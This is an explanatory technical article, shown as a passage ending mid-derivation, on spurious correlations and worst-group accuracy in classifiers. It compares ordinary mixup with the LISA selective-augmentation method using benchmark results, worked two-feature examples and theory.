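# Mixup and selective augmentation against spurious correlations, compared with reweighting and meta-learning

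## Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or an online comment, one of a fixed set of labels. It learns to do this from labeled training examples. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training examples but not where people will use the model. A classifier that relies on the shortcut does well where the link holds and fails where it doesn't. Because the link usually holds, ordinary test scores may barely reflect these failures.

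*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image dataset that has become the standard illustration of a spurious correlation. Each image shows a bird cut out of an existing photograph and pasted onto a new scene. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The scenes show water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

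The task is to name the kind of bird. The bird itself is therefore the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label. The background is the spurious attribute, the feature that carries the shortcut; papers also call it the domain, the bias label or the confounder. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups:

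| Group | Training pictures | Share | Background suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | the right label |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | the wrong label |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | the wrong label |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | the right label |

Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training pictures in total and 56 in the smallest group. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for all four groups, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the same counts. The 4,555 pictures whose background suggests the right label are bias-aligned. The other 240 are bias-conflicting, and they are the only evidence in the training set against the shortcut.

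### The average and the worst group

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take *n* training examples, each an input *x* with a label *y*, a model *f* with adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

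Every example has equal weight, so a group's influence on the result is proportional to its size. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1.

To see what this does to the small groups, researchers measure the error in each group separately and keep the highest. In the form that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use, the worst-group error is

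$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \Pr\big[f(x) \neq y \,\big|\, (x,y) \text{ in group } g\big]$$

Worst-group accuracy is one minus this number, or equivalently the lowest accuracy that the model reaches on any group.

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. In the 2019 study, a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on Waterbirds with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A second run, stopped after one pass through the training data, reached 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group.

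The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so that the rare groups contain enough pictures to measure. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which is 1.2% for waterbirds on land. If accuracy on that group fell from 100% to 60%, the average would drop by less than half a percentage point, and if it fell to zero, the average would drop by 1.2 points.

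Other papers take the plain average over the test images, which gives the rare groups much more weight. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists ERM at 84.1% on average and 69.1% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer also use the plain average, because the training weights make little sense when some groups are missing from training, and their ERM run reached 93.6% and 74.9%. Averages from different papers therefore often measure different things. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on this weighting, but it still ranges from 60.0% to 74.9% across these three sources, with the same dataset and the same kind of network. A method's gain is therefore meaningful only when measured against the ERM baseline from the same set-up.

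Larger models that never trained on Waterbirds also have trouble with it. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them on its test images. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, which matches images to text; 38.0% for SAM 3, a segmentation model; and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model instructed to ignore the background. CLIP and SAM 3 scored only 60.0% and 64.1% overall, so some of their worst-group errors may come from difficulty with the two categories rather than from the backgrounds.

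### A two-number example

Two numbers are enough to reproduce the problem. Let each input be a pair (core, shortcut). The core is +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0. The shortcut is also +1 or −1, and it has the same sign as the core in 95% of examples. In Waterbirds terms, label 1 is "waterbird", the core is the bird and the shortcut is the background, so (+1, −1) is a waterbird on land. A training set of 1,000 examples with equal numbers of each label looks like this:

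| Input (core, shortcut) | Label | Examples | Rule "follow the core" | Rule "follow the shortcut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1 | 475 | right | right |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 475 | right | right |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | 25 | right | wrong |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 25 | right | wrong |

A model that follows the shortcut gets 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. Using the core feature instead would give 100% on both, but training doesn't always settle on that solution.

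The start of training partly explains this. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the two products and predicts label 1 if the sum is positive. If both weights start at zero and the loss is logistic, the first training step raises each weight in proportion to how well its number agrees with the label on average. That agreement is 1.00 for the core and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the shortcut, so the shortcut gets nearly as much weight as the core. On a bias-aligned example the two contributions add up to 1.90 (in units of the step size), while on a bias-conflicting one they nearly cancel and leave 0.10. The prediction is still right, but a little noise would change it.

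Real core features are noisy, and this matters more. Suppose the core feature randomly has the wrong sign in 10% of examples because the bird is small or half hidden. Following the core then gives 90% accuracy in every group, while following the shortcut still gives 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. Combining the two features doesn't improve the average. They disagree in 14% of examples, with the shortcut right in 9.5% and the core right in 4.5%, so the rule with the best average accuracy always follows the shortcut. ERM therefore minimizes its objective by learning that rule.

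A large network can fit every training example whichever feature it uses. The ERM networks in the 2019 study classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, but failed on new examples from that group. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues explained this by how many examples a network has to memorise. In the noisy version above, a network that relies on the core feature has to memorise the 100 examples where that feature is misleading, while one that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the 50 bias-conflicting examples. If training tends towards solutions that memorise less, it will tend towards the shortcut.

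They tested the idea on a larger version of the two-number example, with 100 noisy core numbers and 100 much cleaner shortcut numbers per input. Of the 3,000 training examples, 90% were bias-aligned. Even with extra weight on the small groups, large models got about 55% of the worst group wrong on test data, compared with 28.5% for the best small model, although the large models did better on average. The harm from model size disappeared when the groups were equal in size. They also proved a version of the result for linear models. The explanation is less certain for a ResNet-50 on photographs, but their experiments on Waterbirds and a dataset of faces showed the same pattern.

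### The other datasets

The faces come from CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Women make up 94% of the blond faces, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 photographs. The dataset summary in Yao and colleagues swaps the label and attribute, with "man" and "woman" as the classes, but in their appendix hair colour is the label, as in the other papers. The appendix also lists women without blond hair as a minority group, although by its counts they are the largest group, with 71,629 photographs.

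MultiNLI is a text dataset with 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so the presence of such a word is the spurious attribute. In the smallest group, which has 1,521 pairs, the second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first.

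In CivilComments, the input is an online comment and the label is whether it is toxic. The spurious attribute is a mention of one of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Combining each identity with each label gives 16 groups. Training set size varies between papers. Yao and colleagues used 269,038 comments, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 148,304.

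Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. In the usual version, colour agrees with the label for 80% of the training images. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. As in the noisy two-number example, the shortcut is the better predictor in training. The link between colour and label reverses at test time, so a model that relies on colour can score well below chance.

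The relevant version of MetaShift is a cat-versus-dog classification task in which cats appear more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. It has only 2,276 training images, but its smallest group makes up 8.6% of them, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds.

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Results from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues (2019) |
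| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues (2019) |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | Sagawa and colleagues (2019) |
| CivilComments | 92.2% | 56.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| Colored MNIST | 27.8% | 0.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| MetaShift | 91.3% | 82.6% | *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* |

The gap runs from under 9 points on MetaShift to over 50 on CelebA. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and concluded that some benchmarks do not measure method performance meaningfully. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that Waterbirds contains mislabelled pictures, and even a few could matter in a group as small as 56.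 Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that for some class a larger share of the model's positive predictions are false alarms. In a medical test, that harm could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

### What a remedy can change, and what labels it needs

Selective augmentation makes new training examples, for instance with mixup, which blends two existing ones. Reweighting changes how much each existing example counts in the average loss. Meta-learning adds an outer objective that adjusts the ordinary training procedure.

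Which of these a practitioner can use depends heavily on who has labelled the spurious attribute, and where. Class labels come with the dataset, but somebody has to record separately that a given picture shows a forest. Yang and colleagues distinguish three levels of labelling:

- **Training and validation data.** Every training example has a known group, so a method can choose pairs to blend by their attribute, or set a weight for each group directly.
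- **Validation data only.** Training has to run without group labels. The validation set (held-out examples for choosing settings) can still show which settings help the worst group, and Jo and colleagues use it to work out weights for the training examples as well.
- **Nowhere.** A method must infer the groups somehow or make do with the classes.

Without attribute labels, a method can lose what distinguishes it from others. Yao and colleagues' method, LISA, uses labels and attributes to choose pairs of examples to mix. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without attribute labels, LISA scored the same as ordinary mixup on all twelve datasets, including 77.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

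Attribute labels on validation data seem easier to do without. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training on six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points, relative to a stopping point chosen with full knowledge of the groups. Stopping when accuracy on the worst *class* peaked, which needs no attribute labels, lowered it by an average of 1.8 points, though by 5.0 points on CelebA.

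Waterbirds probably makes validation labels look more useful than they would be on other datasets. Sagawa and colleagues composed its images themselves, so they were able to balance the validation set. They warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy could be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

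## Ordinary mixup

Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples instead of on single examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced it as a general way to improve classifiers, with no particular interest in shortcuts. The method draws two training examples at random and averages both their inputs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

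Each label *y* is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both formulas. With λ = 0.7, mixing a photo of a waterbird on a lake with one of a landbird in a forest gives a single image in which both scenes are visible, labeled "70% waterbird, 30% landbird".

The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. Smaller values of α push λ towards 0 or 1, so most blends look like one of the originals, and mixup turns into ERM as α approaches zero. Larger values of α push λ towards one half. About two thirds of blends take at least 90% from a single image at α = 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues used for some of their networks, compared with about 6% at α = 2, which Yao and colleagues used.

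Two variants appear often in work on shortcuts. *CutMix* (2019) replaces the transparent overlay with a patch, because overlays look unnatural and seem to confuse the network about which cues to use. *MixMo* (2021) writes the operation as

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j$$

where *M* is a mask of ones and zeros with average value λ, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The label follows the area, so a patch that covers 30% of the picture contributes 30% of the label. *OA-CutMix* (2026) notes that practitioners still use CutMix routinely and that it often beats more complex schemes. On Waterbirds the area rule could plausibly do harm. A patch cut from a waterbird picture may contain only lake, and the label would still give it credit for "waterbird".

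Manifold mixup blends the network's internal representations of two inputs instead of the inputs themselves, so it can be used on text, where averaging two sentences word by word would make no sense. For text, Yao and colleagues blend the output of a pretrained language model.

### Accuracy and overfitting

Mixup was designed partly to reduce the memorisation that ERM allows in large networks. Older forms of augmentation add flipped or slightly rotated copies, but they require knowing which changes preserve the label, and each copy stays within its own class. Mixup doesn't require this knowledge. It also trains the network on points between examples of different classes, which encourages predictions to change linearly from one example to the other.

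Mixup helped on ordinary image benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues used it to cut a ResNet-18's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error fell from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training pictures, mixup improved a ResNet-50 by only 0.2 points after 90 passes through the data, but by 1.5 points after 200. It made a small speech network slightly worse, and large values of α led to underfitting on ImageNet. Blending only examples with the same label did not produce the gains, though some selective methods discussed later do this for a different purpose.

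The effect on memorisation was much larger. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. By the end of training, the ERM network had fitted more than 99% of the corrupted labels and misclassified 44.6% of the test images. A mixup network with α = 32 fitted only about 14% of the corrupted labels and misclassified 12.7% of the test images.

The effect of this resistance to memorisation on a shortcut is unclear. For a network that relies on backgrounds, a waterbird in a forest is much like a mislabelled landbird. If mixup stops the network from memorising that picture, the network may learn to recognise the bird instead, or it may leave the picture misclassified, as the mixup network did with most of the examples that had corrupted labels.

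### Why random pairs preserve the shortcut

Take the two-number example again, where 95% of the (core, shortcut) inputs are bias-aligned. If mixup draws both members of a pair at random, both are bias-aligned with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The possible pairs are as follows, where λ is the weight on the first example:

| Pair | Share of pairs | A typical blend | Its label | Does the shortcut fit the label? |
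|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aligned, same label | 45.1% | (1, 1) | 1 | exactly |
| Both aligned, different labels | 45.1% | (2λ−1, 2λ−1) | λ | exactly |
| One aligned, one conflicting, same label | 4.75% | (1, 2λ−1) | 1 | no |
| One aligned, one conflicting, different labels | 4.75% | (2λ−1, 1) | λ | no |
| Both conflicting | 0.25% | (1, −1) | 1 | no |

In the second and most important row, blending (1, 1) with (−1, −1) gives an input whose two numbers are both 2λ−1. A model can ignore the core and still get the exact label, λ, by adding 1 to the shortcut and dividing by 2. In Waterbirds, a blend of 70% waterbird on water and 30% landbird on land has a background that is 70% water, so the background predicts the intermediate label as well as it predicted the original ones.

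The third and fourth rows do contain evidence against the shortcut. In the third, the shortcut number varies while the label stays at 1. In the fourth, the label varies while the shortcut stays at 1. Together these rows make up 9.5% of pairs, while bias-conflicting examples make up only 5% of the original data, so one might hope that mixup doubles the evidence. But a bias-conflicting example supplies only part of each such blend, and the two effects cancel. The two examples are independent draws and λ is the same for input and label, so for any input feature *s*

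$$\text{Cov}(\tilde{s},\tilde{y}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big]\;\text{Cov}(s,y)$$

Mixup shrinks the variances of *s* and *y*, and the covariance between any two features, by the same factor, which is 2/3 when α = 1. Every correlation is therefore unchanged, at 1.00 between core and label and 0.90 between shortcut and label.

Mixup therefore doesn't change the best weights for a linear model with squared loss, which depend only on those variances and covariances. In the noisy version of the example, where the core is wrong 10% of the time, the best linear fit gives the shortcut about twice as much weight as the core, with or without mixup.

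Random mixup doesn't change the start of gradient training much either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a similar example in which the core has strength β<sub>c</sub>, the shortcut has strength β<sub>s</sub>, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a share *a* of examples. Its linear model behaves differently depending on whether β<sub>s</sub>(2*a* − 1) exceeds β<sub>c</sub>. At 95% agreement, the shortcut reaches this threshold when it is about 1.11 times as strong as the core. With logistic loss and weights starting at zero, random mixup multiplies the first gradient update to both weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change the threshold.

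Mixup and ERM give different models over a full training run with logistic loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) considers a single feature that matches the label 75% of the time. ERM learns a weight of log 3, which corresponds to 75% confidence, and the paper proves that this weight does not minimise the mixup loss. The gradient of the mixup loss is positive there, so mixup learns a smaller weight. That weight is still above zero, so the model makes the same predictions with less confidence. If the feature is a shortcut, the model still misclassifies every bias-conflicting example.

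Deep networks are nonlinear, so random mixup could still help them. Any help would have to come from how the networks learn, because the blended data contain the same shortcut at the same strength.

### The record on worst-group accuracy

Two studies compare ordinary mixup with ERM on several of the standard datasets. The results shown here from Yang and colleagues are for training and validation data without attribute labels.

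| Dataset | Yao and colleagues: ERM | Yao and colleagues: mixup | Yang and colleagues: ERM | Yang and colleagues: mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 56.2% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 46.4% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 3.1% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| MetaShift | – | – | 82.1% | 79.0% |

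Yao and colleagues use the name "mixup" for three techniques in their results: plain mixup on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, CutMix on CelebA, and manifold mixup on CivilComments. On CelebA, the difference between CutMix and ERM is smaller than the standard deviation across ERM runs (3.7 points). Across all twelve datasets of Yang and colleagues, mixup averaged 60.0% and ERM 59.9%. Mixup scored higher on seven, lower on four and the same on one.

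The studies disagree most on Waterbirds, where one reports a loss of 7.5 points and another a gain of 8.4. The average accuracies suggest a possible reason. In the runs of Yao and colleagues, mixup lowered the average on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 81.0%. That average seems to weight the groups by their share of the training set, where the two bias-conflicting groups make up only 5%. If so, most of the 16-point fall came from the two large groups, whose combined accuracy must have dropped from roughly 98% to roughly 81%. The shortcut gives the right answer on pictures in these groups, so greater reliance on the background can't explain the drop, and the network must have become worse at the task in general.

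Yang and colleagues found the opposite. They chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which shows the best each method can do. On the worst Waterbirds group, mixup scored 78.2% and ERM 69.1%. Mixup also raised accuracy with all four groups weighted equally, from 83.1% to 88.9%. Mixup seems to have worked as ordinary regularisation in this study and harmed the fit in the other, with worst-group accuracy rising or falling along with accuracy on the other groups.

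It is harder to say why the fit differed. Gentler mixing could explain Yang and colleagues' better result, since α = 2 produces many half-and-half pictures, but it may not be the reason. They list a default α of 0.2 and a search range from 1 to 10,000, and at the top of that range almost every blend is half and half.

Training length is another possible explanation. Yao and colleagues trained on Waterbirds for up to 300 passes through the data, while Yang and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps, or about 113 passes at their default batch size. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) argues that mixup can become harmful when training goes on too long. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying training length and α separately on Waterbirds.

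Part of the gain may also be due to a baseline that scored low by chance. The ERM score of 69.1% has a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs. In a separate comparison of architectures, Yang and colleagues report 76.5% for ERM on Waterbirds with a ResNet that had standard ImageNet pretraining, which is close to mixup's score.

Baselines matter even more on CivilComments. The two mixup scores are close, at 67.2% and 65.8%, but the ERM scores are 7.2 points apart, which explains most of the difference between a large gain and a small one. CivilComments may also be a poor test of shortcuts, because Yang and colleagues class its main problems as rare attributes and rare classes. However, Yao and colleagues measured as strong an association between attribute and label in CivilComments as in Waterbirds.

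On CelebA, the comparison between mixup and ERM depends on how models are selected. The two methods performed equally well when Yang and colleagues selected models without attribute labels. When they selected by worst-group accuracy on the test set, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose to 62.6%, while mixup's stayed at 57.8%. These results don't support mixup as a remedy for spurious correlations, and may be some evidence against it.

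As a control, Yao and colleagues also balanced the group sizes in Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, which removes the link between attribute and label. Mixup then beat ERM on all three, by 0.6, 0.2 and 2.8 points. It had lost to ERM on the unbalanced versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. This fits the idea that ordinary mixup improves a classifier in general but does little to reduce its reliance on the shortcut, though the first two margins are small.

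*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists mixup and CutMix as generic augmentations that researchers have used against shortcuts. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) point out in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that random augmentation doesn't target any particular shortcut and may cover up signs of disease, which are often small and local. Their own method, in which a network learns from a teacher trained on a small unbiased subset, consistently did better than the augmentation methods they tested.

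Some shortcuts sit in one place, such as a chest drain in an X-ray, while others spread over the whole image. This difference probably matters for CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. The patch can miss a chest drain or copy it into an X-ray of a healthy patient, but every patch contains part of a pattern that covers the whole image.

### What theory says about rare features

The most favourable theory of mixup concerns rare features, which seem similar to rare groups. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) first question the usual explanation, that mixup works because it makes the network behave linearly between examples. On CIFAR-10 they blended inputs and labels with different weights, for instance 0.7 for the inputs and 0.8 for the labels. Mixup still outperformed ERM, so linearity can't fully explain the gain.

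Their alternative uses simplified images. Each image consists of patches, one of which contains a feature that identifies the class. In most examples this feature is common, such as a brown cow, and in a small share ρ it is rare, such as a black cow. The other patches contain random noise or weak copies of the common features of either class. The model is a two-layer convolutional network, and the mixing weight is fixed.

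ERM learns the common features quickly. Too few examples contain the rare features for the network to learn them, so it memorises the noise in those examples instead. That noise doesn't help with a new example that has a rare feature, so the weak copies determine the prediction, and the prediction is wrong about half the time. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is at least ρ/2.01.

Mixup changes this by putting both kinds of feature into one patch. If **v** is the common feature of a class and **v′** the rare one, some blends contain a patch of the form

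$$\lambda \mathbf{v} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{v}'$$

A neuron that already responds to **v** also responds to this patch, and the next training step strengthens its response to both. The network therefore learns the rare feature along with the common one. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error falls close to zero at some point in training, even though the rare features appear in only about 10 of 10,000 training examples, ignoring constants. The benefit comes early in training, since in their experiments networks that switched back to ordinary training partway through did at least as well as networks that used mixup throughout.

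The theorem does not cover shortcuts, because every common or rare feature in its model indicates the class, and the only misleading features are weak and unrelated to the label. A waterbird in a forest, by contrast, may look just like the waterbirds in the common group. Only its combination with a forest is rare, and the forest is the strongest shortcut feature for landbirds. The coupling may still help when a small group has unusual core features, for example if the waterbirds on land belong to unusual species. But nothing in the argument implies that the network would give up a feature it has already learned. The same analysis shows that learned features persist after mixup stops, which presumably applies to shortcuts too.

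*For Better or For Worse?* (2024) does consider shortcuts, and reaches a less favourable conclusion. It shows that mixup favours features that vary little within a class. Intuitively, mixup trains the network to output λ on every blend with weight λ, and a feature can support this output only if it looks nearly the same in all examples of its class. This is true of a constant patch of background pixels but not of an object that appears in many poses. Mixup can therefore lead a network to a low-variance shortcut even when a better feature with more variance is available. The general result is a bound on the loss and doesn't describe training, and the experiments are small. But the paper does offer a reason why mixup might sometimes be worse than ERM on the worst group, which the theory of rare features can't.

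Zou and colleagues built on the framework of Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), who argue in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that augmentation works by changing how easily a network learns each feature. Their example is a cow detector that learns to rely on grass. Blurring the pictures removes much of the grass's fine texture but leaves the cow's shape, which becomes the easier feature to learn.

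Their theorem is narrower than the example because it assumes an augmentation that makes all the good features equally common and represents the misleading feature as random noise unrelated to the label. It doesn't cover mixup, which the paper mentions only as a case for future study. However, one of their experiments does involve a real shortcut. In each pass through the training data, they randomly shifted a spurious feature by up to two pixels and left every other pixel alone, and test performance improved significantly. The shift made the shortcut harder to learn without altering the core feature, whereas a random blend fades the bird and its background by the same amount.

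## LISA, which blends pairs chosen by label and attribute

Random mixup preserves a shortcut because about 90% of its pairs contain only bias-aligned examples. Yao and colleagues' method, LISA ("Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation"), keeps the mixup formulas but blends two examples only if they share the label or the spurious attribute, not both. It therefore needs the label and the attribute of every training example.

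Here, a predictor is invariant if its output doesn't change with the spurious attribute while the label stays the same. Earlier methods tried to enforce invariance by adding a penalty to the loss, with uneven results. Invariant risk minimisation, one of these methods, reached 75.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Yao and colleagues' experiments, while giving the small groups more weight reached 88.0%. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation did better, with 70.3% against 66.0%. LISA adds no penalty and changes only the training data.

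### The algorithm

The first rule pairs examples with the same label but different attributes, such as a waterbird on a lake and a waterbird in a forest. The blend shows two overlapping birds against a mixture of water and trees, and its label is 100% waterbird whatever the mixing weight. The second rule pairs examples with the same attribute but different labels, such as a waterbird in a forest and a landbird in a forest. The blended background is still forest, and the label depends on the mixing weight.

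One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a mixing weight λ. All the experiments use Beta(2, 2).
2. Draw a batch of training examples.
3. Choose the same-label rule with probability *p*<sub>sel</sub>, and otherwise the same-attribute rule.
4. For each example in the batch, pick a random partner that satisfies the chosen rule.
5. Blend each example with its partner, inputs and labels alike, and update the network on the blends alone.

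Yao and colleagues tune *p*<sub>sel</sub>, using 0.5 on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, and 1 on CivilComments, where the same-attribute rule therefore never applies. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the same-label rule for datasets with many attribute values or a weak shortcut, and the same-attribute rule for datasets with a strong one. These criteria conflict when a dataset has both many attribute values and a strong shortcut. CivilComments and Waterbirds both score 0.87 on their measure of association, which runs from 0 to 1, but CivilComments has eight identities and Waterbirds only two backgrounds. CelebA scores 0.31. Each rule helped when used alone on the three image datasets, and the same-attribute rule did slightly better.

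Step 4 also changes how often the network trains on each picture. Suppose step 2 draws Waterbirds pictures at their natural frequency. The same-attribute rule then pairs each of the 3,498 landbirds on land with a waterbird on land. There are only 56 waterbirds on land, so each serves as a partner about 62 times in one pass through the data. In the experiments on shortcut datasets, Yao and colleagues went further and drew a batch from every group, which makes all groups equally common, so LISA as they ran it combines blending with resampling.

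### Both rules on the two-number example

In the two-number example, LISA can produce four kinds of (core, shortcut) blend, with λ as the weight on the first example:

| Rule | Pair | Blend | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 2λ−1) | 1 |
| Same label | (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (−1, 1−2λ) | 0 |
| Same attribute | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (2λ−1, 1) | λ |
| Same attribute | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | (2λ−1, −1) | λ |

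Under the same-label rule, the label stays fixed and the shortcut number can take any value between −1 and 1. Since λ is as likely to be 0.3 as 0.7, the shortcut number has the same distribution for label 1 as for label 0. Under the same-attribute rule, the shortcut stays fixed and the label can take any value between 0 and 1, averaging one half whether the shortcut is 1 or −1. In both cases the shortcut alone gives no information about the label, even to a nonlinear model.

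Random mixup left the correlation between shortcut and label at 0.90. Either of LISA's rules reduces it to zero, as does any mixture of the two. In the noisy version of the example, the best linear fit after random mixup still favoured the shortcut. The best linear fit on LISA's blends gives the shortcut no weight, and the resulting classifier is 90% accurate in every group.

Every pair in the table consists of one bias-aligned and one bias-conflicting example. LISA uses only such pairs, which made up just 9.5% of random mixup's draws. The bias-conflicting examples are 5% of the data but half of the examples LISA blends. Training on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples equally often, without blending, would also bring the correlation to zero, so the example doesn't show whether blending itself helps.

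One reason it might is that large networks can memorise a small group, and showing them the same 56 pictures more often doesn't prevent this. LISA puts each of those pictures into a new blend every time, which should make it harder to memorise.

### What the theorem proves

Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and random mixup in a simplified setting. There are two labels, *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and two attribute values, *d* = R and *d* = G (red and green, as in Colored MNIST). The inputs in each group follow a Gaussian distribution:

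$$x \mid y, d \;\sim\; N\big(\mu^{(y,d)}, \Sigma\big)$$

The four groups have different means but the same covariance Σ. The difference between the classes is the same for both attribute values:

$$\Delta = \mu^{(1,R)} - \mu^{(0,R)} = \mu^{(1,G)} - \mu^{(0,G)}$$

Both labels are equally common, and so are both attribute values. Each of the two small groups makes up a share α of the data, with α < 1/4. (At exactly 1/4, all groups would be the same size and there would be no shortcut.)

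The classifier to aim for is linear with slope Σ<sup>−1</sup>Δ, because it uses only what separates the classes within each attribute value. ERM instead works from the difference between all examples of one label and all examples of the other:

$$\tilde\Delta = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=0]$$

This difference includes the shortcut. In the noise-free two-number example, Δ is (2, 0) and Δ̃ is (2, 1.8). The theorem measures how well the two agree with a quantity that works like the cosine of an angle:

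$$\xi = \frac{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\tilde\Delta}{\|\Delta\|\,\|\tilde\Delta\|}, \qquad \|v\| = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

A small ξ means a strong shortcut. Theorem 1 assumes that, for some sufficiently large constant *C*,

$$\xi < \min\left\{\frac{\|\tilde\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|},\, \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|\tilde\Delta\|}\right\} - C\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] \ge \|\tilde\Delta\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta\|\,\|\Delta\|$$

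It concludes that for every value of *p*<sub>sel</sub>, the worst-group errors satisfy

$$\hat{E}_{\text{LISA}} < \min\big\{\hat{E}_{\text{ERM}},\, \hat{E}_{\text{mixup}}\big\} + O_P\!\left(\frac{p\log n}{n} + \frac{p}{\alpha n}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *p* the number of input features. The last term is sampling error. It vanishes when even the small groups contain many more examples than there are features.

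The proof uses linear regression with squared loss, where the fitted slope is the inverse variance of the inputs times their covariance with the label. For ERM that covariance points along Δ̃, and random mixup gives the same slope. Under LISA's same-label rule, the average blend for each label lies halfway between its two group means, so the classes differ by exactly Δ. The same-attribute rule compares the labels within one attribute value, which also gives Δ. Writing δ for the difference between the two attribute values, the slopes are

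$$b_{\text{ERM}} \propto \big(\Sigma + a_0\,\delta\delta^{\top}\big)^{-1}\tilde\Delta, \qquad b_{\text{LISA}} \propto \big(\Sigma + a\,\delta\delta^{\top}\big)^{-1}\Delta$$

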